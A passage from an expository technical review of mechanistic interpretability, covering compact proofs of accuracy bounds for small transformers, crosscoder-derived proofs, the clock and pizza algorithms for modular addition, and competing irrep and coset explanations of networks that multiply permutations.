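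Proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter, but their bounds are usually looser, because each further simplification loses some information unless the network follows the explanation exactly. Understanding a network can still help to prove things about it, since among proofs of similar length, better use of the explanation raises the bound, as the mean+diff trick does. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Even the lowest bound in the table is far above the straight-line baseline, since brute force limited to 2²¹ operations would prove an accuracy of practically zero.

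The operation counts stop falling at about 2²¹. The versions in the lower rows would need fewer operations than the others if the numbers ranged much higher than 63, because their operation counts grow more slowly with the range. At the range tested, their bounds are looser and their proofs are little or no shorter.

A separate comparison keeps the proof strategy fixed and varies how faithful the explanation is. Several versions replace S with its largest rank-one piece, and this approximation suits some of the 151 networks better than others. The team measured the fit by the ratio between the sizes of the largest and second-largest pieces. For one version, the line of best fit was

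tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

A network with a ratio of 500 would have a tightness of about 0.54, and one with a ratio of 750 about 0.59. The R² was 0.41, so the ratio accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. With longer sequences or a wider range of numbers, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42.

This is moderate evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound at the same length. The line comes from the version with the clearest trend. In that version, the verifier calculates its error allowance from the size of the leftover pieces, so some relation was inevitable. The comparison is also between networks that fit the same explanation to different degrees, rather than between two explanations of one network. Wu and colleagues later made the second kind of comparison with a verifier for permutation networks.

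### Counting what an explanation leaves open

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is the team's attempt to measure understanding directly. It counts the values still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming that the structure in the explanation is right. Brute force treats the network as a black box that gives 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only the entries of C, D and S and of two small tables for position, which come to 12,800 values, or about 2¹⁴. With 20 numbers in a sequence instead of four, the black box would have about 2¹²⁶ values, while the cubic proof would still need about 2¹⁴.

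Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The parts of a proof that the team couldn't shorten seemed to correspond to the parts of the network it didn't understand. For example, it couldn't explain how the network copies 64 different numbers through activations with only 32 dimensions, so every proof had to calculate the copying table in full.

Proofs can also reveal something about the network. Replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changed the bound, which implies that the direct contribution varies little with the final number. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a fundamentally new insight.

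The count is a coarse measure of understanding. The sub-cubic proofs in the table all leave 2¹² or 2¹³ dimensions unexplained, although their bounds range from 0.702 to 0.283. Another version with about 2¹³ dimensions proved an accuracy of only 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The count is also calculated as if the explanation's structure were correct, so a simple but false explanation would score well. Unexplained dimensionality measures how far an explanation compresses the network, and the bound is still needed to check whether the compressed version is faithful.

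### How small errors compound

The low-rank treatment of both tables gives a bound of 0.610, and the treatment that takes the least compute gives 0.283. Most of this drop comes from errors that are small, but nobody knows how to prove they are small with little compute.

The score table S is a product of four weight matrices. After the team set aside the largest pieces of each matrix, what remained looked like noise. In one network, multiplying the four remainders together gave a table of errors in which two entries in the same row differed by at most 1.85. These are scores before the network divides them by √32, and on that scale a step from one number to the next is worth about 7. The errors are therefore too small to make the network prefer a smaller number. But a shorter proof has to avoid multiplying the matrices in full, and the cheaper methods give much larger limits:

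| How the verifier limits the error | Difference it must allow for |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them, then use a shortcut | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
| Use the shortcut at every stage | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 |

The shortcut sets an upper limit on the differences within a row of a matrix product without calculating the product. Suppose the row (1, −2) multiplies a matrix with rows (3, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 4). The result is (3, −1, −6), whose entries differ by up to 9. The shortcut ignores the signs in (1, −2) and multiplies the size of each entry by the spread within the corresponding matrix row, which is 2 for the first row and 4 for the second. This gives a limit of 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. The limit is close here, but it grows quickly in a longer product because the signs are ignored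 at every stage.

With an allowance of 97, the verifier can confirm that the largest number gets the most attention only when it exceeds the others by at least about 14. The allowance of 2,732 is larger than the whole range of scores, about 440, so a proof that used it would be vacuous. In this network, using the shortcut at every stage for S reduced the bound from 0.635 to 0.293.

The limits grow because they must hold even if all the errors add up in the same direction. The sum of 32 terms of size 1 with random signs typically has size about √32 ≈ 5.7, but in the worst case it is 32. Multiplying four matrices of this kind involves three rounds of such sums, and more layers would add more rounds. With three rounds, the worst case can exceed the typical one by a factor of about 5.7³ ≈ 180.

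The remainders have some structure, which is a reason not to treat them as random and ignore the worst case. When the team replaced their entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest difference averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. The errors were largest for large numbers. The team guesses that a little noise matters less there because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the other numbers.

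A proof that assumed randomness would therefore have underestimated this network's error, though not by enough to matter. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about the typical case, and later work on networks that pick the second-largest number uses such arguments. Topos Institute also lists sampling as a possible remedy, along with further training to remove the noise.

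### Deriving proofs from crosscoder features

The proofs for the largest of four numbers took a lot of manual work, and a new task would need new proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive such proofs automatically and applies part of the method to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple stories.

A crosscoder is a network that researchers train to describe another network's activations. Its encoder turns activations from many layers into a single list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder approximates every layer's activations from this list by adding up a fixed direction for each active feature. The main crosscoder in this work has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active at a time, and reconstructs the model's activations at 17 points.

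A proof has to show that the model really does turn the features at one layer into the features at the next. Let εₗ be the distance between the model's activations at layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + transition error at layer l

Here Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The transition error is the error the layer would add even if the previous reconstruction were perfect. The verifier does this for each layer, then adds the distance between the final reconstruction and the correct output. The total is an upper bound on the model's loss, which serves the same purpose as a lower bound on its accuracy.

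Errors also compound here. If K were 3 at each of four layers and each layer added a transition error of 0.1, the total error would grow from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0.

Part of the transition error arises because features interact. If one feature raises a neuron's input by 3 and another lowers it by 2, the neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, although the two features on their own would give 3 and 0. To avoid examining every combination, the proof outline keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the influence of the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts on average for only 30 per cent of the total influence on a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this share to 80 per cent, while reconstruction loss increased by about 20 per cent.

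An ablation in the middle of the model gave similar results. When the team kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10 per cent of the performance of its full reconstruction, and one with a moderate penalty retained 63 per cent. A penalty five times as strong concentrated the features further but halved the performance of the full reconstruction. These results are averages over particular inputs, so they show that the error became smaller but don't prove a bound on it.

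The method gives non-vacuous bounds for single layers of ReLU neurons. For the whole model, the error terms are still too large to prove anything useful, and the proof is unfinished. The team has broken attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features but has no complete bound for an attention layer. It has not yet dealt in detail with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations. In the figures of 30 and 80 per cent, the strongest feature can also vary from input to input, and the team would need to extend the proof to use this.

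Even a finished proof of this kind would save work differently from the proofs for the largest of four numbers. The verifier would use each input's feature list as a hint and check the errors one input at a time, whereas the cubic verifier can cover thousands of sequences with a few dozen checks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes grouping similar inputs and breaking down the error better, and expects tighter bounds to require longer proofs. It attributes the remaining gap to the crosscoder, which lists features but doesn't describe the circuits that combine them.

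## Modular addition: from Fourier features to a bound on the nonlinear layer

The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers contain no ReLU neurons, so the proofs about them avoid the part of a network that is usually hardest to compress. Networks that do modular addition have a layer of these neurons. Researchers first identified the waves that the networks use to represent numbers, then worked out what the layers compute from those waves, and only later explained how the ReLU neurons carry out that computation.

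### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

Their explanation is the clock procedure. For a few frequencies k, the network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Attention and the ReLU layer then combine the two inputs as in the school formula

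cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. The output weights turn the results into cos(w(a + b − c)) for each candidate c and add up the frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 50 + 70 = 120, which is 7 modulo 113. If we divide the circle into 113 equal steps, frequency 14 places each number 14 steps after the one before. So 50 lies at step 22, because 50 × 14 = 700 is six full turns and 22 steps, and 70 lies at step 76. Together they make 98, which is the position of 7. Unfortunately 15 lies at step 97, so this frequency alone hardly separates the right answer from a wrong one. At frequency 35, however, 15 lies almost opposite 7. With equal weights, the five frequencies give these scores:

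| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

### The evidence for the clock

A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves and gives the size of each. In the transform of the network's table of input vectors, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable size, and later layers used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the logits reduce to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the total size. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) account for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activations.

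Most individual neurons are also simple. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

The team then replaced or deleted parts of the computation:

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
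| Replace the 433 neurons with their quadratic formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the terms in a + b from those formulas | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of about 4.7. Four more networks, trained from different starting points, each used three or four frequencies, and deleting those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

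This is good evidence about which parts matter, but weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because four of the simplified versions have lower loss than the network itself. The parts the explanation omits slightly hurt performance, so removing them lowers the loss without showing that the explanation matches the network.

### Progress measures

These networks show grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Here the improvement on new examples came after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to look for earlier signs of this improvement.

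They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the waves in a + b at the network's final frequencies. It falls as the general method develops, even if memorised answers still interfere with that method. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies deleted. Memorisation doesn't depend on a few frequencies, so excluded loss stays low until the network starts to rely on the general method.

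The two measures split training into three phases. The network memorised the training examples until pass 1,400. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The general method was therefore developing well before test results improved. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

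The team had worked out the explanation from the finished network, so finding a pattern in earlier versions of the network is some independent support for it. But the measures can't be used to predict when the drop will occur, and calculating them requires knowing the final frequencies. The team noted that excluding each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest loss could remove that requirement.

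### Where the extra factor comes from

The clock procedure has to multiply numbers that depend on different inputs. Attention can do this, since one input can affect how much weight the other receives. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network could only average the two points on the circle before the ReLU layer. The coordinates of the midpoint are

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

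½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The angle w(a + b)/2 is half of what the network needs. ReLU neurons can double it by computing absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t. Subtracting the absolute values of the two coordinates therefore gives approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

Repeating this with the axes rotated by 45 degrees gives the version with sin(w(a + b)). The output weights combine the two versions into |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), the pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues treat the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| as the mark of this algorithm, because it comes from the averaging, regardless of how the neurons carry out the remaining steps.

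The factor is also a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 12 + 6 = 6 and 3 + 9 = 12, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, so one circle isn't enough to distinguish the two sums. A clock with 59 hours has no exactly opposite numbers, but the factor can still fall below 0.03. The constant-attention network was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The ordinary-attention network needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent.

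The constant-attention network also had three fainter circles at double the main frequencies. Numbers that lie almost opposite each other on one circle lie close together on the circle with double the frequency. With all six circles, the network made no mistakes.

### Two measures that separate the algorithms

Zhong and colleagues also wanted to classify networks automatically, and proposed two measures.

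Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the two inputs affect a logit by comparing their gradients. The gradient for an input is the direction in which a small change to its vector raises the logit fastest. Averaging uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the gradients are the same and the measure is 1. Multiplication generally makes the gradients different. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.

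Distance irrelevance tests for the extra factor. It is the spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference largely determines the logit, as in the pizza formula. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

The team then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with more mostly learned the clock algorithm. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and moved towards more ordinary attention as the networks got wider. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged numbers in clean circles, and the team left the others for later study.

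Much of the evidence for the clock would look the same in a pizza network. Both algorithms use a few frequencies, need neurons tuned to them, and fail when an experimenter deletes those frequencies. Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain about 81 per cent of the variance in its logits, because |cos(w(a − b)/2)| averages 2/π over all pairs, its square averages 1/2, and (2/π)² ÷ ½ ≈ 0.81. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence for one explanation until someone has computed the percentage for its rival.

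### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues ran the neurons on every input and showed that they double the angle, but not how they do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, for constant-attention transformers that add modulo 59. Their main network has 512 neurons and uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ. Its input is cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), and its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). For frequency 12, this doubling of the phase holds with an R² above 0.99. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

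Adding up many neurons with evenly spread phases approximates an integral, the area under a curve. If we write s for w(a + b)/2 and t for wc, and set aside the factor that depends on a − b, the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π

To work it out, let θ = s + φ. The ReLU is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2, so the integral becomes

∫ cos θ · cos(2θ + t − 2s) dθ, from −π/2 to π/2

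The second cosine equals cos 2θ · cos(t − 2s) − sin 2θ · sin(t − 2s). The sine part cancels, because its values at θ and −θ are opposite. What remains is cos(t − 2s) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ, or ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), which is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3. The result is

(2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

If cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, the signs inside the ReLU flip. Shifting every phase by π undoes this and leaves cos(t + 2φ) unchanged, so the integral stays the same, which is why the pizza formula contains an absolute value.

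Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's position, and therefore its height, while the size of its weights determines the width. Suppose the network had only 12 neurons, 30 degrees apart, and that a, b and c were all 0. The heights would be 1 at 0 degrees, 0.433 at ±30, −0.25 at ±60 and 0 elsewhere, which add up to 1.366. Each rectangle would be 2π/12 ≈ 0.524 wide, so the total area would be 0.715, compared with the exact value of 0.667. With 24 neurons it would be 0.678. The real network has over a hundred neurons for frequency 12.

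### Bounding the error in one pass

Yip and colleagues tested this account by using it to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every input. They adopted the standard of compact proofs, which require less computation than checking every case. Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128 ≈ 228 million operations. They aimed for a number of operations comparable to the layer's 65,536 input weights.

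ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear, so a table of each input's separate contribution describes it exactly. For |x|, the integral is (4/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which has an average absolute value of about 0.85.

The slope of this curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. A rectangle of width 0.05 centred on its phase adds an error of at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.0125 = 0.00125. If its centre is 0.1 away from the phase, the error is at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01. The verifier adds up these maximum errors, then adds an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. The calculation doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers every input and every candidate.

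The team divided the errors by the average size of the integral. A bound of 1 would be vacuous, because ignoring the layer's output altogether would do as well:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are informative, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Most of the gap arises because laying the rectangles end to end shifts them away from their phases, and the verifier has to assume that all the resulting errors have the same sign. In fact, too many rectangles in one stretch of the curve partly offset too few in the next, but the team knew of no way to prove this with little computation.

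As in the proofs for the largest of four numbers, the bound is loose but takes far less computation than running every input. The more detailed explanation helps here, because treating the layer as a black box would prove nothing with so little computation.

The team repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. These 100 networks contained 358 groups of neurons that shared a frequency, and the actual errors were small in 295 of the groups. For those 295, the median bound was 0.40 before dividing by the average size of 0.85, and 99 per cent of the bounds were informative. So the account closely fits many, but by no means all, of the trained networks.

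None of this bounds a network's accuracy. The proof omits several smaller terms, such as the neurons' biases and the signals that bypass the ReLU layer. The allowances are also too large. Suppose a = b and each of the four frequencies contributes 1 to the correct candidate's score. The correct candidate then scores about 2.1 higher than the next-best candidate, but the allowances for the two candidates add up to about 2.8. A verifier that applied the two allowances separately could not rule out a wrong answer, even though the network is right on every pair.

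### A pizza network with clock logits

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fits the logits of their constant-attention network better than the pizza formula does, explaining 98 per cent of the variance against 86 per cent. For the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula fits better, explaining 99 per cent of the variance against 85 per cent for the clock formula.

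The difference comes from a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at double the main frequency. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b lie almost opposite each other, the pizza's factor is close to 0 but −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the second wave helps where the pizza is weak. If the second wave had a quarter of the main wave's strength, the combined factor would be 0.25 instead of 0 for opposite inputs, and 0.75 instead of 1 for equal inputs. The logits would then depend less on a − b and be more like a clock's.

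Zhong and colleagues noticed the circles at double the frequency but thought they mattered little to the final predictions. They got their 99 per cent fit for the pizza formula by isolating one circle at a time, which removes the doubled frequency. Their result describes the main mechanism and the other describes the whole output, so both can be right. But together they weaken one argument for the original clock explanation. The clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in Nanda's network, well above the 81 per cent expected from a pure pizza mechanism, but it also explains 98 per cent in a network that cannot use attention to multiply its inputs.

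### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* tries to settle the matter with a coarser description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number's remainders can identify it. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the number that all the cosets share.

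A wave can pick out a coset in the same way. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron tuned to it can respond to all numbers with certain remainders after division by 6. Because 67 is prime, the wave doesn't repeat exactly within the 67 numbers, and the neuron responds most strongly to one number and less to others the further they are from it on the wave. The paper calls a group of numbers that are close together on the wave an approximate coset. In its account, every network finds the answer by overlapping a few approximate cosets, whether it forms them with the clock or the pizza algorithm.

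One prediction is that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. The team proved that m randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δ times its own score, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.25, eight frequencies are enough, and doubling n requires about one more. A logarithmic curve fitted measurements over a wide range of moduli well. Replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks of up to four layers left accuracy at 100 per cent in a large share of the settings tested.

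This supports the shared description but doesn't show that the networks carry it out in the same way. The paper also leaves open how many neurons each frequency needs, and why networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learn about n/2 frequencies while networks with trainable inputs learn only a few.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that ordinary-attention networks don't learn the clock's first step. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). If the phases φ and ψ are equal, two numbers describe the inputs to all neurons of one frequency, and these are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, up to scale. If the phases are independent, the description takes four numbers, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock's cos(w(a + b)) appears in neither case.

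The study trained 703 networks for each of four designs and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases for the two inputs are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. In both attention designs, the pairs were close to that line. A statistical distance between the two designs' patterns was 0.02 to 0.03, compared with at least 0.17 between either of them and a design that keeps the inputs separate.

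The team also recomputed Zhong's two measures on all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, whereas Zhong had sampled 100 for gradient symmetricity. The scores of the two attention designs overlapped, so neither measure always identifies the design. However, the distance between the designs was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, and the team labels the latter a very strong difference in its own table. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also contained the product term that the clock needs. There is strong evidence that the first layers are very similar, but rather weaker evidence that two separate algorithms never occur.

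### Why training produces these waves

A theory of training could also support an explanation, by showing that networks should be expected to develop the features the explanation describes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention, mostly trained on all sums modulo 23. Like Yip's team, they found that each neuron used one frequency, that its output phase was double its input phase, and that the phases of neurons sharing a frequency were evenly spread. Their networks used all 11 possible frequencies.

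For the theory, they replaced ReLU with squaring, which makes the total easy to work out. Averaging over evenly spread phases gives each frequency a contribution proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. For 3 + 9, adding all 11 frequencies with equal weight gives the correct answer, 12, a score of 5.25. The candidates 6 and 18, which are double the inputs, score 2.375, and every other candidate scores −0.5. He et al. call the result a flawed indicator, since a perfect one would single out 12. They describe the averaging as a majority vote in which the neurons' errors cancel.

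In their account, training starts from random weights that contain a little of every frequency. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts out larger, and with its output phase closer to double its input phase, grows exponentially faster and ends up dominating. The team compares this to a lottery whose tickets are the random starting weights. They also divide grokking into three stages, but with different boundaries from Nanda's. The network memorises in the first stage and generalises in the next two, as weight decay removes noise and sharpens the waves.

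He and colleagues later studied groups in general and proved that, for commutative groups such as clock addition, random starting weights lead to evenly distributed frequencies and phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that theories that begin by writing the weights as waves presuppose the description they are meant to explain. It sets out to derive the waves from statistics of the training data instead.

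These theories make the evenly spread phases and the doubled phases less surprising, but they cannot replace measurements on a particular network. Of the 100 networks that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, 78 had the doubled phases at every main frequency, and only 54 passed their test for evenly spread phases.

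## Multiplying permutations: two rival explanations of one network

The waves that networks use for clock addition are entries of the clock's irreps. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks handle every finite group this way, using larger matrices when the order of multiplication matters. Stander and colleagues rebuilt their network for permutations of five objects and found no sign that it multiplies matrices, except in the sign irrep, where each matrix is just the number 1 or −1. In their account, the network sorts permutations into cosets and uses these to rule out wrong answers.

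### The irrep account

Chughtai and colleagues describe three steps for inputs x and y:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of some irrep ρ.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(x ⋆ y).
3. For each candidate z, multiply the result by the matrix of z's inverse. The logit is the trace of this product, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

For the right candidate, the last product is the identity matrix, and no other matrix in an irrep has a larger trace. With three objects and the triangle matrices, if x swaps the first two places and y the last two, multiplying their matrices gives the matrix for CAB. The candidate CAB scores 2, ABC and BCA score −1, and the three swaps score 0. On a clock, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock procedure is a special case.

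The main network for five objects used two irreps, the sign and one made of 4 × 4 matrices. These matrices come from shuffling five coordinates, just as the triangle matrices come from shuffling three. The trace of each matrix is the number of objects its permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The score of z therefore depends on how many objects z and x ⋆ y send to the same place. It is 4 if they agree on all five objects, 2 if they agree on three, and −1 if they agree on none.

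### Four lines of evidence

Chughtai and colleagues began with the logits, which correlated at 0.77 with the trace of the 4 × 4 irrep, 0.51 with the sign, and zero with the other irreps. The two traces together explained 84.8 per cent of their variance. Using only this part of the logits lowered the loss by 70 per cent, whereas removing the 4 × 4 trace raised it to 7.23.

They then examined the weights. Each of the network's three lookup tables could vary in up to 120 independent directions. Just 17 of these, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices, account for almost all of the two input tables and 94 per cent of the output table. Discarding the other 6 per cent of the output table lowered the loss by 12 per cent, and keeping only that 6 per cent gave a loss of 4.80, no better than guessing.

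Of the 128 neurons, seven work only with the sign, 119 only with the 4 × 4 irrep, and two never fire. In the 119, the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y) explain 39.6 and 37.1 per cent of the variance, while the entries of ρ(x ⋆ y) explain only 11.3 per cent. About 12 per cent remains unexplained. Even so, the team could recover the 4 × 4 matrix of the product from the activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

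The fourth line of evidence is ablation. Deleting the component that encodes ρ(x ⋆ y) ruins the network's performance, as described earlier, but deleting the much larger components that encode ρ(x) and ρ(y) separately does not change the loss.

Recovering the product matrix from the activations adds little evidence beyond the pattern in the logits, because the logits are weighted sums of the activations. If the logits contain the traces for all 120 candidates, then some weighted sums of the activations must give the entries of ρ(x ⋆ y), however the neurons computed them. A network that produced the same logits without multiplying matrices would therefore pass the same test.

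### How ReLU neurons would multiply matrices

The second step requires multiplication, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do. Four neurons are enough for the sign, as described earlier. For the larger matrices, Chughtai and colleagues had only a conjecture. If s and t can only be −1, 0 or 1, then

st = ReLU(s + t − 1) + ReLU(−s − t − 1) − ReLU(s − t − 1) − ReLU(−s + t − 1)

For s = 1 and t = −1, only the third ReLU is above zero, and the result is −1.

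This account has two problems as a description of the trained network. The formula needs a constant inside each ReLU, but the hidden layer has no bias, and the input tables contain almost nothing besides the two irreps, neither of which has a constant part. The formula also needs more neurons than the network's 119. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices ordinarily takes 64 products, or 256 neurons at four per product. The team expected networks to find a more efficient method and gave Strassen's algorithm as an example, but that still takes 49 products, or 196 neurons. Each neuron could perhaps serve several products at once, but nobody showed that this happens. Wu and colleagues conclude that this account leaves the ReLU step as a black box.

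The account also doesn't explain some of the differences in how often networks learned each irrep. Across 50 training runs, networks learned the 4 × 4 irrep described above more often than the other irrep of the same size, which is the product of the first with the sign representation. They never learned the 6 × 6 irrep.

### The coset account

Stander and colleagues found the coset pattern by plotting the numbers that a neuron looks up for its inputs. These took only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole coset. To measure this, they added up the variance within each coset and divided the total by the overall variance. For one neuron and a subgroup of 20 permutations, which has six cosets, the ratio fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to below 0.00001 after 130,000. The permutations of five objects have 156 subgroups, few enough to try them all on every neuron. In 228 networks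 (128 for five objects and 100 for six), more than 99.2 per cent of the neurons had a ratio below 1 for some subgroup, and most were below 0.000001.

One of the team's examples is a neuron that detects whether x ⋆ y moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Since y acts first, this happens exactly when y moves the object to some place p and x then moves whatever is in place p to place 1. The neuron looks up these values:

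| Place p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, if x moves the object in place p to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if y moves the object in place 5 to place p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The left value is constant on right cosets and the right value on left cosets. If y moves the last object to place 2 and x moves it from there to the front, the two values sum to 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron does not fire. If x instead keeps the first object where it is, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires. Its output weights are lower for the 24 candidates that move the last object to the front, so firing lowers their scores relative to the others.

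However, the neuron can also output zero when the last object does not end up in front. For example, if x moves the object in place 4 to the front, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4, which ReLU turns into zero. Of the 25 combinations, five give a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative sum. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fires in the ten negative cases, so both neurons output zero only when the last object moves to the front.

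There are 25 ways to choose a starting place and a final place, so 25 such pairs of neurons could solve the whole task. A wrong candidate differs from x ⋆ y on at least two objects, so at least two pairs count against it, while none counts against the right answer. Trained networks are less regular, and many combine several kinds of subgroup.

### Evidence that fits both accounts

The neuron in this example also fits the irrep account. Functions that depend only on which object ends up in front form a five-dimensional space, made up of the constants and a four-dimensional part that belongs to the 4 × 4 irrep. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero, so the left lookup table has no constant part and is an exact combination of entries of the 4 × 4 matrices. Each team could have described this table correctly without noticing the pattern the other team found.

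The logits don't distinguish the two explanations either. Stander and colleagues argue that the network in effect counts the cosets that z and x ⋆ y share, and they prove that such counts can correlate with traces. For cosets of the type "moves the object in place a to place b", the count is the number of objects that z and x ⋆ y move to the same place, which is exactly one more than the trace of the 4 × 4 irrep.

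Their case against the irrep account therefore rests on other findings. They could not find any irrep's matrices in the lookup tables, except those of the sign irrep. Output weights had an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons that track the same coset, but about zero between neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though the latter often share an irrep. Neurons for one type of ten-element subgroup used one 5 × 5 irrep in some runs and the other in the rest, yet behaved identically. These results show that knowing a neuron's irrep is not enough to know what it does, but they don't show that irreps are irrelevant.

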